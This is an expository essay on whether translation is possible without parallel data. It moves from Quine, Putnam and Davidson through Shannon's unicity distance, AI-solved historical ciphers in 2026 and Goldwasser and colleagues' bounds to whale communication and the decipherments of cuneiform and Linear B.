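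For the digits, the subsets were defined by the ten digit labels. For turning celebrity photographs into cartoon faces, they were male, female, black hair and other hair, which an existing AI model could label automatically. For whales, someone would have to know that a set of calls and a set of English texts concern the same thing, such as feeding. This requires less than parallel data, but it still requires outside knowledge about meaning, and a mistaken guess would end up in the translation.

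Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that a single correct pair can also be enough to identify the true translator if it is sparse, which roughly means that each feature of the source affects only a few features of the translation. More precisely, for every source feature there must be a group of output features whose only shared influence is that feature. Looking for the sparsest translator limits the possible errors to shuffling the features and distorting their individual scales. Matching the distributions leaves only finitely many such distortions, like the temperature mirror, and one randomly chosen pair almost certainly rules them out. The mirror changes every temperature except the mean, so one day known to be warm is enough to rule it out. In practice, with noise, the researchers recommend up to ten pairs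 for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

One pair is still parallel data. Confirming that the true whale translator is sparse would seem to require already having it. Both theorems also assume that every source item has exactly one counterpart in the target, which seems unlikely for whale calls and English sentences.

### A happy conversation through a wrong translator

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether anyone could ever tell that a translation made without parallel data had succeeded. They suggest that millions of fluent English accounts that stay consistent with one another would be a good sign. But if the translations closely match what an English language model expects, people could use them to predict the source accurately even if they are wrong. This leads to their puzzle, in which two beings converse happily through a translator that is wrong.

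In the swamp, for example, a speaker of the unknown language says *dak mur*, meaning that alligators eat snakes. A translator using dictionary B tells the English speaker that snakes eat frogs. She agrees and adds that frogs eat alligators. The translator renders this as *mur pel*, which the other speaker understands as "snakes eat frogs". Both have heard a true and relevant reply, so they could keep talking without noticing the mistranslation.

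The conversation goes wrong if somebody mentions cannibalism or an alligator appears. In the second case, the English speaker shouts "Alligator!", the translator says *pel*, and the other speaker looks for a frog. The puzzle therefore depends on the two speakers never discussing anything that breaks the symmetry and never having to act together on what they hear.

A wrong translator has many more chances to make a detectable mistake in a real language. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine translators of separate paragraphs who conspire to mistranslate "reef" as "ocean basin" throughout. The resulting text places many sea turtles at the basin, and GPT-3 assigns it about a thousandth of the probability of the correct version. The translators could change the turtles too, but Goldwasser and colleagues expect them to get caught in a "web of deceit" eventually. This depends on English containing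 enough asymmetric facts about the source's world, which is plausible for topics like sea turtles but much less so for topics that only whales know about.

### Quine's rabbit

The discussion so far has assumed that a correct translation exists, even if we cannot identify it from the data. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied this in *Word and Object* (1960). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument through a translator who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits are present and when an owl is. The speaker assents to the rabbits and dissents from the owl.

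A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every answer that supports the first guess supports the second equally well. Pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether they are the same gavagai doesn't settle the question, because asking it requires a translation of "same", and the second translator can interpret that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as". Either translator can keep their guess by changing how they translate other words.

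Quine concluded that there is no fact about which guess is right. He thought that physical facts must settle any fact about meaning, and that the relevant ones are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. If all of a speaker's behaviour fits both translations, no other fact can favour one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues' mermaid would not help, because two mermaids could disagree about whether to translate a word as "rabbit" or "rabbit part", and by Quine's argument neither would be wrong.

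This example is probably not a serious problem for someone who wants to know what whales are talking about. Confusing rabbits with undetached rabbit parts would never send a hunter to the wrong place, whereas confusing snakes with alligators would. Quine also argued more generally that translations of whole sentences can differ in more serious ways. The further a sentence is from anything observable, the less behaviour there is to constrain its translation.

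### Putnam's permutation

In the swamp example, the word for "eats" stayed fixed while the nouns changed, so an asymmetric fact could decide between the translations. Hilary Putnam's version, from around 1980, is more destructive because it allows the verb to change too.

Let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the objects in the world, such as alligator to snake, snake to frog and frog to alligator. Give each noun the reshuffled object as its new meaning. For the verb, take the set $R$ of pairs in which the first animal eats the second, and replace it with

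$$R' = \{(\pi(a), \pi(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}.$$

We can call the new relation "zeating". Alligators eat alligators, so snakes zeat snakes, and *dak dak* is true again under dictionary B. The reshuffle leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. Adding more facts, even asymmetric ones, cannot help distinguish the translations because the reshuffle changes the relations along with the objects.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis summarizes the claim as saying that there is "no semantic glue" to stick words to their referents. He calls this thesis "incredible" and replies that some meanings are more eligible than others. Eating is a natural relation that marks a real similarity between events, while zeating is a patchwork that can be explained only by describing eating and then the reshuffle. For Lewis, the best interpretation balances making the speakers' claims true with giving their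 words eligible meanings. On the usual reading of Lewis, a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes this reading and the dispute over whether Lewis held that view.

A practical translator would call this a preference for simplicity. Describing "zeats" takes more bits than describing "eats", so a method that favours short descriptions rejects "zeats". That seems right, but Lewis meant similarities in the world, while a program measures simplicity in some vocabulary, usually a human one. The constraint that excludes absurd translations can therefore also project human categories onto whales. If whales have a single call for a kind of echo that takes an English speaker forty words to describe, a preference for short English descriptions will favour translating it as "fish".

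### Charity

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, renamed the problem "radical interpretation" in 1973. A speaker calls a sentence true because of what they take it to mean and what they believe about the world. An interpreter who knows neither can explain the same judgment with different combinations of meaning and belief. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and then works out what they mean.

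Davidson gave the example of a friend with good eyesight who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". We have more reason to think the friend uses the word differently than to think they misjudged the position of the mast. Quine had already observed that people reinterpret their neighbours' words when doing so makes what they say less absurd, as *A New Approach to Charity* recounts. Davidson went further and argued that charity is a condition of interpreting anyone, because an interpreter who allowed speakers to be wrong about everything could assign their words any meaning.

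The swamp translator relied on charity from the beginning by rejecting any dictionary that made the sentences false. Using a language model as the prior is also a form of charity, because it favours translations that are plausible to us.

But charity can go badly wrong. Suppose the speakers wrongly believe that snakes, not alligators, eat their own kind, so they say *mur mur* instead of *dak dak*. The correct dictionary, A, makes one of their four sentences false. Dictionary C makes all four true: alligators eat snakes, snakes eat frogs, frogs eat alligators, and alligators eat alligators. Because of one mistaken belief, a translator who counts true sentences picks C and gets every word wrong, even though the English would look sensible.

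The principle of charity is a reasonable safeguard when the speakers talk about many ordinary things that the interpreter can also observe. If they state hundreds of facts about each animal, the rest would outweigh one false belief. When there is little text, or the speakers' views on a subject are unusual, charity replaces their opinions with ours. This is worrying because unusual opinions are often what people most want from a translation.

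Charity also cannot provide evidence for the translations it selects. If we choose a translation because it makes the speakers sound sensible, their sounding sensible is not evidence that the translation is correct. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that principles of this kind add nothing of substance if any behaviour would confirm them.

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) replaced agreement with a better version of charity. The interpreter should attribute to Karl, Lewis's imaginary subject, the beliefs and desires that we would have in Karl's place. If the swamp people once saw a snake swallow a shed skin, we might have made the same mistake, so the interpreter can leave it in the translation. To judge this, the interpreter must know what the speakers have seen. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does.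 Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the interpreter may use any facts about Karl except those about his mental life and the meanings of his words.

### Radical interpretation of neural networks

Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project on a real person, because nobody has the physical facts. Researchers can have nearly all of those facts for a neural network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) therefore proposes a computational version of the project. The task is to work out what a network believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment.

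The aim is a "thought log" of a network's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% credence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Finding concepts is not enough, because a network with active concepts for killing and humans might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters a great deal whether a proposition is a goal or a belief.

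Chalmers discusses two kinds of constraint on such readings. An information constraint ties a state's meaning to what normally accompanies it. If a pattern of activation appears when the input is about cats, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats. A use constraint ties meaning to the state's effects, so it is also evidence if amplifying the pattern makes the system talk about cats. In the swamp, we could break the circle by noticing which word people shout when an alligator surfaces, which applies the information constraint, or by shouting the word and seeing what they do, which applies the use constraint.

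Researchers trained a classifier, called a probe, to read from the activations of an Othello-playing network whether a square held a black tile. When they altered the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This result is much stronger evidence for the probe's reading than a correlation alone.

Chalmers notes that interpreting a state by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that interpreting it by its use often leaves many indeterminacies. Meaning may also depend on the environment. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the oceans of another planet contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry, so a person there and a person on Earth can have matching internal states but think about different substances. We could not distinguish such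 cases from a complete record of a network's internals. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment, or settling for a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here".

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the older objection that if several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint equally well, a thought log reflects the interpreter's earlier choices, and there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to recover. According to the abstract, we must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that interpretation fixes what a system believes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead discusses "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the corresponding beliefs. This avoids arguments about whether models have minds, but it doesn't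 obviously avoid the indeterminacy, since a model that fits two incompatible interpretations would seem to have both sets of quasi-beliefs.

Friedman and Duede (2026) worry in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers project their own concepts onto models. Probes of a network trained on Othello games gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe for truth has a similar problem. Most sentences labelled true in a dataset are also widely believed by experts, so the probe may be detecting either truth or expert belief.

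Finding a case where these rivals differ can sometimes separate them, as with the swamp dictionaries. One probe trained to detect truth in affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general. It is harder to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it as a basis for action, as a builder might accept a high cost estimate to be safe. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make this distinction. They propose varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately and observing the model's behavior, because belief should respond only to the evidence, while acceptance should also change with the stakes.

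## How much text it takes to rule out wrong readings

No amount of text will expose some wrong translations, such as those in the three-animal example, but most wrong translations eventually turn a sentence into nonsense. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how much text this takes for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A codebreaker usually knows what language the message is in and lacks only the key.

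### The unicity distance

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, in the same way throughout the message. The key is the table of replacements. There are $26!$ possible tables, so identifying the right one takes $H(K) = \log_2 26! \approx 88.4$ bits.

Decrypting a message with a wrong key gives a roughly random string of letters, and very few such strings are English. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of their neighbours, each would carry $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A letter of real English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the text before it makes it fairly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy $D$. About $2^{-DN}$ of all strings of $N$ letters make sense.

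Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, multiplies this proportion by the number of keys to get the expected number that produce a sensible message:

$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-DN} = 2^{H(K)-DN}.$$

With 20 letters this is about 22 million, though many of those keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. With 40 letters it is less than one in 800 billion. It reaches one when

$$N = \frac{H(K)}{D} = \frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28.$$

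Shannon called this length the unicity distance. Beyond it, we expect only one reading to make sense. The theory matched experience with real messages. Shannon reported that a message of 30 letters nearly always had a unique solution, while it was usually easy to find several solutions for a message of 20.

Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, assumes a redundancy of 3.53 bits per letter and gets a unicity distance of 25 letters. He recommends requiring more text than this as a safety margin. One published formula adds 20 bits to the key size, which raises the requirement to 31 letters, but Shapiro suggests that 50% above the unicity distance might be a better standard.

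A much shorter text can be enough if there are few keys. Somebody wrote "YB: YRFGRE" in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's *Faerie Queene*. Moving every letter 12 places along the 24-letter Elizabethan alphabet gives "LO: LESTER", meaning Lord Leicester. There are only 24 such shifts, and Shapiro estimates a one in 458,000 chance that any of them would produce a sensible eight-letter text by accident.

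### What free choices cost

The calculation assumes that the key determines the message. Many alleged decipherments instead let the reader choose as they go along, for example by giving a sign several possible sounds or by leaving the vowels to be guessed. Suppose the reader may choose among $k$ values for each sign, and may choose afresh every time the sign appears. A text of $N$ signs then has $k^N$ readings for every key. This case can be worked from Shannon's formula. The expected number of sensible readings becomes $2^{H(K) + N\log_2 k - DN}$, which reaches one at

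$$N = \frac{H(K)}{D - \log_2 k}.$$

Every letter still supplies 3.2 bits of evidence against wrong readings, but the reader's freedom cancels $\log_2 k$ of them.

| Values allowed per sign | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 74 |
| 8 | 442 |
| 10 | no length is enough |

With ten possible values per letter, the reader has 3.32 bits of freedom for each letter but only 3.2 bits of evidence. The expected number of sensible wrong readings grows by about 9% with every letter, so a longer text makes the decipherment less certain. The number of values beyond which more text stops helping depends on the estimate of redundancy. It is about 9 with a redundancy of 3.2 bits, and between 11 and 12 with Shapiro's figure.

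Ruling out wrong readings takes far less text if the reader chooses each sign's value once instead of at every occurrence. If the reader picks one of ten values for each of the 26 signs and keeps to it, the key grows by 86 bits and the unicity distance rises only to about 55 letters. The rule for reading the signs can therefore be quite eccentric, as long as the reader has to follow it throughout.

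The cryptologists William and Elizebeth Friedman applied a similar standard in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957), a study of messages that enthusiasts claimed to have found in Shakespeare's works, mostly to prove that someone else wrote the plays and poems. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* lists their requirements for the message. It must make sense and be grammatical, but it need not be true, since people can encipher lies. The Friedmans also required the system to leave no room for guesswork, so that anyone else who applied it would get the same message. That requirement keeps $k$ at one in the formula. Without it, a decipherer who keeps trying may find a sensible message that nobody enciphered.

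The *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, an Italian romance of 1499, contains a hidden message that passes. The initials of its 38 chapters spell, in Latin, "Brother Francesco Colonna loved Polia passionately". At about 3.2 bits per letter, this provides around 120 bits of evidence, and the reader makes hardly any choices to read it.

Shapiro gives a similar case from the sixteenth century, a pseudonymous dialogue whose 14-line prefatory poem spells THOMAS SEBILLET down its margin. If there were five such poems, and the name could run down either edge, the reader had ten places to look. If the reader could take any of the first ten letters of each line, there would be $10^{14}$ possibilities (the bottom row of the table), and the name would prove nothing.

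Claims about Shakespeare still fail in this way. The literary critic Elaine Scarry argued in 2016 that Shakespeare and the poet Henry Constable hid each other's names in their sonnets. From the line "My love my trueth and black disdaind estate", for example, she took 14 of the 36 letters and rearranged them to spell HENRY CONSTABLE. There are about $2^{68}$ ways to pick and order 14 letters from that line. Some of these give the same string because letters repeat, which leaves roughly 58 bits of choice. Fourteen letters of English supply only about 45 bits of evidence, and Scarry had further choice because she also picked the line.

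### Ciphers that AI solved in 2026

Most of the historical ciphers that AI systems solved in 2026 are at the other extreme. The best known is a letter that Napoleon's stepson Eugène sent on the emperor's orders in March 1809 to Auguste de Marmont, a French general on the Adriatic coast. It survived as one poor reproduction in a 1969 military journal. In *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, Church (2026), an AI engineer who had never worked on historical ciphers, published a full reading and a script that regenerates it. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, he gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and the model finished in six hours.

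DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how GPT-6 Astra deciphered a Napoleonic letter. The model cut the scan into lines and transcribed about 1,300 cipher units, which included 155 different signs. Common letters had several signs each, so simple frequency counts could not identify them. An earlier researcher had already identified 33 letter values, covering a third of the text. The model wrote a program to search for the rest, scored the results against nineteenth-century French, and found that 29 signs stood for whole words, such as *de* and *vous*. It then checked each proposed value everywhere else the sign appeared.

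We can estimate how secure this solution is by assuming, generously, that each of the 155 signs could have meant any letter or any of 10,000 words. The key would then have about 2,060 bits. French is about as redundant as English, so the unicity distance would be around 640 units, half the length of the letter. The model also had to work out which handwritten shapes were the same sign, but that adds a few hundred bits at most. This estimate supports Church's statement to Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" of an incorrect key producing coherent, historically consistent text.

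Anyone can largely verify such a solution by applying the published key and seeing whether French comes out. It doesn't matter whether a historian, an amateur or a language model found the key, or how. A few rare signs could still be wrong even when the key as a whole is certain, because a sign that appears only once gets about 3.2 bits of evidence from its context, and picking its letter takes 4.7 bits.

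An order from Napoleon, printed in 1865, also supports the reading. It told Eugène to send Marmont the positions of the French and allied armies in cipher. The letter gives those positions in nearly the same sequence and with the same numbers, including 40,000 Bavarians around Munich and Passau. GPT-6 Astra may well have seen the order in training, so the match is not fully independent evidence. But remembering the order would not have helped the model make the text fit a fixed table of signs, and the program recovered the same main content after Church removed Marmont's memoirs and other Napoleonic texts from its scoring material. The letter also has the phrase "a few troops or a rabble" where the printed order has only a row of dots.

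Other solutions have had different amounts of support:

- GPT-6 Astra found the key to an 82-letter German Enigma message from 1941. The machine's settings amount to less than 80 bits, so 82 letters are plenty, and a specialist confirmed both key and text. The model also proposed a reading of a German radio message from 1918, but DeepTech reports that the key's date doesn't quite match the message and that nobody has reproduced the result.
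- Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Anthropic's model solved a 370-year-old puzzle of just 64 numbers within a day. Sixty-four letters supply about 205 bits of evidence. That is ample if a short rule produces the text, but a solver who could assign letters freely to more than 43 different numbers would use it all up.
- Klee (2026), in *The Farnese letter*, recovered the key to a papal letter of 1542 written in digits without spaces. The code 73 means *d*, but 7 and 3 separately mean *n* and *m*, so even someone with the key can read some passages in more than one way. If every code has one or two digits, this freedom costs at most about 0.7 bits per digit, which the redundancy of Italian can cover over several pages, though perhaps not in every word.

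Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese engineer who keeps the standard online list of unsolved ciphers, said in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. But ciphers are an unusually favourable case, because their solvers know the language and the key is small. Anyone who claims to read Linear A or the Indus script has to supply a language as well, and every word they are free to choose adds to the key.

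### Choosing the most plausible translator

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this kind of counting from ciphers to unknown languages. Their method starts with $m$ source texts, $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, and a family of candidate translators $f_\theta$. Here $\theta$ stands for the settings that specify one translator, $\Theta$ is the set of all settings allowed, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidates. The prior $\rho(y)$ is the plausibility of an English text $y$. Maximum likelihood chooses

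$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}.$$

Each term measures how surprising one translation is as English, so the method picks the translator whose output is least surprising overall. The theory covers only translators that give different texts different translations, which rules out a translator that turns every text into "Hello".

This is less demanding than aligning two sets of embeddings, because the correct translator only has to avoid producing texts that the prior rules out. Whales presumably never discuss smartphones, but that doesn't count against the translator.

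Suppose that a wrong translator produces impossible English for more than a fraction $\gamma$ of source texts. Its chance of getting through $m$ texts without doing so is less than $(1-\gamma)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\gamma m}$. With $|\Theta|$ candidates, the chance that any such translator survives is at most $|\Theta|e^{-\gamma m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{|\Theta|}{\delta}.$$

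The code of ten symbols and ten known words has 3,628,800 possible dictionaries. With 99% confidence, 198 texts would eliminate every dictionary that produces nonsense more than 10% of the time.

This limits nonsense but not error, since a translator that swapped "left" and "right" throughout might produce almost no nonsense. To bound the error, we need to know how often a mistranslation produces nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified languages where we know this rate.

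### The common nonsense bound

In one of these models, the source has no grammar that the translator can use. It shares with English only that some things are never said in either, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Let $T$ be a set of texts that the source might express and $P$ a larger set of plausible English texts. The model removes each possible text from both sets with probability $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ measures the common ground, here the share of texts that are nonsense in both languages. All remaining texts are equally likely, so word frequencies provide no clues.

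A mistranslation lands on shared nonsense with probability of about $\alpha$. A translator that is wrong about a fraction $\epsilon$ of texts therefore produces nonsense at a rate of about $\alpha\epsilon$, and the earlier argument applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen translator satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\theta) \le \frac{6}{\alpha}\max\left(\frac{1}{m}, \frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln\frac{6|\Theta|}{\delta}.$$

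More samples reduce $1/m$, but not $16/|T|$. Once $m$ exceeds $|T|/16$, the guarantee stops improving, because the source has a limited number of different texts that could expose a mistake. A family with more candidates needs more evidence, as a cipher with a larger key does, and the bound is useless if the family contains every possible way of matching texts.

A learner with translated pairs has an error bound of about $\ln|\Theta|/m$. Without pairs, the bound in this model is larger by a factor of about $1/\alpha$ and has a floor set by $|T|$. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. For some families of translators, no method can do better by more than a constant factor, because the data leave ambiguities that no method can resolve.

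### The knowledge-graph bound

The other model has sentences with parts, like those about who eats whom. English has $n$ concepts, and the source talks about an unknown $r$ of them. Each sentence relates one concept to another. For every ordered pair of concepts, English contains that fact with probability $p$. The source copies the English entry with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise decides independently, again with probability $p$. At $\alpha = 1$ the two sides agree about everything the source can discuss, and at $\alpha = 0$ their facts are unrelated. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most

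$$c\left(\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{\alpha^2 m}} + \frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the average number of facts per concept and $c$ is a fixed constant. In the detailed version of the theorem, $d$ is $pr$, so only facts about concepts that the source also discusses count.

The square-root term shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, but $\log n/(\alpha^2 d)$ does not contain $m$. It covers ambiguities that remain after the translator has heard every sentence, such as circles of three animals. Halving the common ground changes it to

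$$\frac{\log n}{(\alpha/2)^2 d} = \frac{4\log n}{\alpha^2 d},$$

so the source needs four times as many facts per concept to keep the same guarantee. Keeping the other term steady also takes four times as many sentences, or sixteen times as many if the extra facts come from quadrupling the number of concepts.

The square arises because agreement is only statistical. The correct translator makes more sentences match English facts than chance would, by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, and detecting an excess half as large takes about four times the evidence. In the common nonsense model, one piece of nonsense is enough to rule out a translator, so halving $\alpha$ only doubles the evidence needed.

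Suppose the two sides agree perfectly, English and the source have the same concepts, and half of all possible facts are true. Under these assumptions, the detailed theorem guarantees an error below 10% only with about 56,000 concepts and two billion sentences. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic, so they are mainly useful for showing how the requirements change as the common ground shrinks.

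Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial languages. For the knowledge graph, they used 9 source concepts, 10 English ones and about 5 facts per concept, and repeated each test with 20 random languages. Accuracy improved with more agreement and with more source concepts. The second result supports the less intuitive prediction that richer languages are easier to translate. For common nonsense, they used 100,000 source texts and five random runs, and tracked the average error of the translators not yet ruled out. The experiments show that the mathematics describes these toy languages and that results on small ones can be much better than the guarantees, but they can't show that any animal's communication resembles these languages.

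### Applying the theory to whales

The theorems assume that the correct translator is among the candidates. If part of a sperm whale call's meaning depends on its rhythm, and the transcription omits rhythm, every candidate is wrong. Maximum likelihood will still return one of them, with no warning that it is wrong. Researchers could add candidates, but this increases $|\Theta|$ and therefore the amount of text they need. If they have too little text, they may have to use a set of candidates that excludes the correct translator.

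The prior must also give every true translation some probability. In the common nonsense model, a single true sentence with zero prior probability permanently eliminates the correct translator. The knowledge-graph model avoids this by spreading half of the prior's probability evenly over all possible sentences. Language models also rarely assign zero probability, but they can give true statements very low probability. If whales often say things that sound absurd in English, the method goes wrong in the same way as the principle of charity. Telling the language model that a sperm whale is speaking helps only to the extent that people already know what whales are likely to say.

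The theory assumes unlimited computation, so it covers whether the data identify a good translator but not whether a program could find it. The number of possible arrangements of a 100,000-word dictionary has more than 456,000 digits. Real programs search a tiny part of such a space and may stop at a translator that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The Marmont search could also get stuck this way, but its failures would have been obvious because the output would not have been French. Failures are harder to notice in a program built on a language model, which can produce good English wherever it stops.

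Goldwasser and colleagues reasonably conclude that translating animal communication may be feasible if it is complex enough. But nobody knows $\alpha$, $d$ or $|T|$ for whales, so nobody can use these formulas to calculate a whale translator's error. If whale conversation resembles the cows' "I'm here. Where are you?", recording more of it will not lower the minimum error. It would help a great deal if calls were built from reusable parts, because a translator would then need a dictionary of parts rather than an entry for every call.

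A research team could still estimate how much freedom its translator had. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a translation network with 5 billion parameters, which takes 80 billion bits to specify at 16 bits each. If each letter of output supplies 3.2 bits of evidence, then by Shannon's formula the network would need to produce 25 billion letters before its English was meaningful evidence of a correct translation. Most of those 80 billion bits presumably describe human languages and not the source, so the real requirement is lower. But unless the team can say how much lower, it has not shown that its translator had too little freedom to invent the message.

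## New texts and independent readers: how decipherments were confirmed

Counting a decipherer's choices in bits works only if someone knows what the choices were. Two older checks work even when the choices are unknown. One is to have several people translate the same text without consulting each other, since readings that depend on personal choices should differ. The other is for the decipherer to fix the rules before seeing a new text, so that the rules cannot have been adjusted to suit it.

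### Four sealed translations

In the 1850s a few scholars claimed that they could read Assyrian cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks in clay, and that many of its signs had six, seven or eight different readings. Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, had read an eight-sign name as that of Nebuchadnezzar, the king of Babylon. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* describes a critic's objection that, if the signs were as flexible as Hincks said, the name had 393,216 possible readings. That is almost 19 bits of choice. Some sceptics suspected a hoax.

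Hincks had some parallel data. Inscriptions from Persepolis repeat the same text in three languages, and he could already read the Old Persian version. He matched its royal names with those in the version in Akkadian, the language of Assyria and Babylon, and worked out approximate sounds for more than 100 signs. He also recognized that Akkadian was related to Hebrew. But these results did not show whether he could read an Assyrian text without a translation beside it.

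William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up cuneiform, suggested a test to the Royal Asiatic Society in London. He would translate an unpublished inscription, and judges would compare his version with the one that Henry Rawlinson, Hincks's rival, was preparing for the British Museum. The text was 800 lines long, written on an eight-sided clay column from the Assyrian city of Ashur. *Comparative Translations*, which the Society published in 1861, records that Talbot's sealed packet arrived in March 1857. Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar who was visiting the Society that month, asked to take part, and the Society's secretary added Hincks. Hincks received his copy so late that he had only 18 days, and he expected to translate not much more than half. None of the six judges considered himself an expert in Semitic languages, but they only had to compare four English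 translations.

The judges reported that the versions agreed closely in their general sense and often in their wording, and that the numbers matched particularly well. The versions by Hincks and Rawlinson, who had the most experience, were closest to each other. Where the versions differed badly, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. The Society accepted the decipherment on May 29, 1857, according to a history of the test by Torres Torres.

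Two Victorians who knew their Bible might both have settled on Nebuchadnezzar, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a match between two random choices among 393,216 readings, which would happen about once in 393,216 attempts. A long unpublished text is a much better test, because nobody could guess 800 lines of it. However, Rawlinson had already said that the column recorded the campaigns, building works and hunts of King Tiglath-Pileser I. If the others had heard this, their agreement about the subject is weak evidence, though their agreement on numbers and on the details of particular lines is much stronger.

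Agreement between independent translators also cannot reveal an error they all share. Hincks and Rawlinson had studied each other's results for years, and Talbot presumably learned from both. In the swamp example, four translators who had all learned dictionary B, which gives every animal the wrong name, would produce the same wrong translation of every sentence. So the 1857 test showed that the rules for reading cuneiform left little to personal choice. The evidence that the rules were correct came mostly from the Persian royal names and the language's resemblance to Hebrew. Scholars still read the column as a royal inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I, and Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01* gives the whole text online with an English translation.

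### Grammar before sounds

The decipherers of Linear B had no bilingual inscription. Chadwick, who joined Michael Ventris a few weeks after the breakthrough, recounts the work in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958). The tablets, found first at Knossos in Crete and later at Pylos on the Greek mainland, use about 89 signs. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Many entries end with a small picture and a number, so even someone who couldn't pronounce a word could see that the tablets were lists of people, animals and goods.

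In the 1940s the American scholar Alice Kober looked for grammar without guessing how the signs sounded. The word in front of the sum at the bottom of a list had to mean "total". It had two forms, one for men and some animals and another for women and other animals, so the language distinguished genders. Kober also found sets of three words, each with a short form and two variants one sign longer. She took these "triplets" as further evidence that words changed their endings.

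In a syllabic script, changes in word endings reveal which signs share a consonant or a vowel. The Latin word for "master", for example, is *dominus*, *domini* or *domino* depending on its role in the sentence. Written in syllables, these forms would end in three different signs, for *nus*, *ni* and *no*, which share a consonant. The masculine words *dominus* and *servus* would end in signs that share the vowel *u*, and the feminine *domina* and *serva* in signs that share *a*. A reader who knew no Latin could work out these groups by collecting such alternations.

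Ventris, an English architect who worked on the script in his spare time, did this on a large scale. He listed 159 words from Pylos that seemed to change their endings, and added evidence from alternative spellings and from places where a scribe had corrected one sign to another. By September 1951 he had arranged most of the common signs in a grid with fifteen rows, one for each consonant, and five columns, one for each vowel. Here is a small part of it, using the numbers that scholars give the signs, with the sounds that he later found:

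| | Vowel 1 (*i*) | Vowel 2 (*o*) | Vowel 5 (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consonant (*n*) | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Another consonant (*s*) | 41 | 12 | 31 |

The grid greatly reduced the number of guesses needed. Matching 65 signs with 65 syllables one by one takes about 302 bits of information, while labelling fifteen rows and five columns takes about 47. The real grid had gaps and mistakes, so the reduction was smaller, but a good guess about one sign now limited the possible values of a dozen others.

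### Cretan towns and an unexpected language

Ventris expected the language to resemble Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy. In June 1952 he tried reading Kober's triplets as place names with their adjectives, like "Athens" and "Athenian". He guessed the sounds of three signs. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it began so many words. Signs 06 and 37 resembled the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus. If 06 was *na*, every sign in its row in his grid began with *n*, and if 37 was *ti*, every sign in its column ended in *i*. Sign 30 was in both that row and that column, so it would be *ni*.

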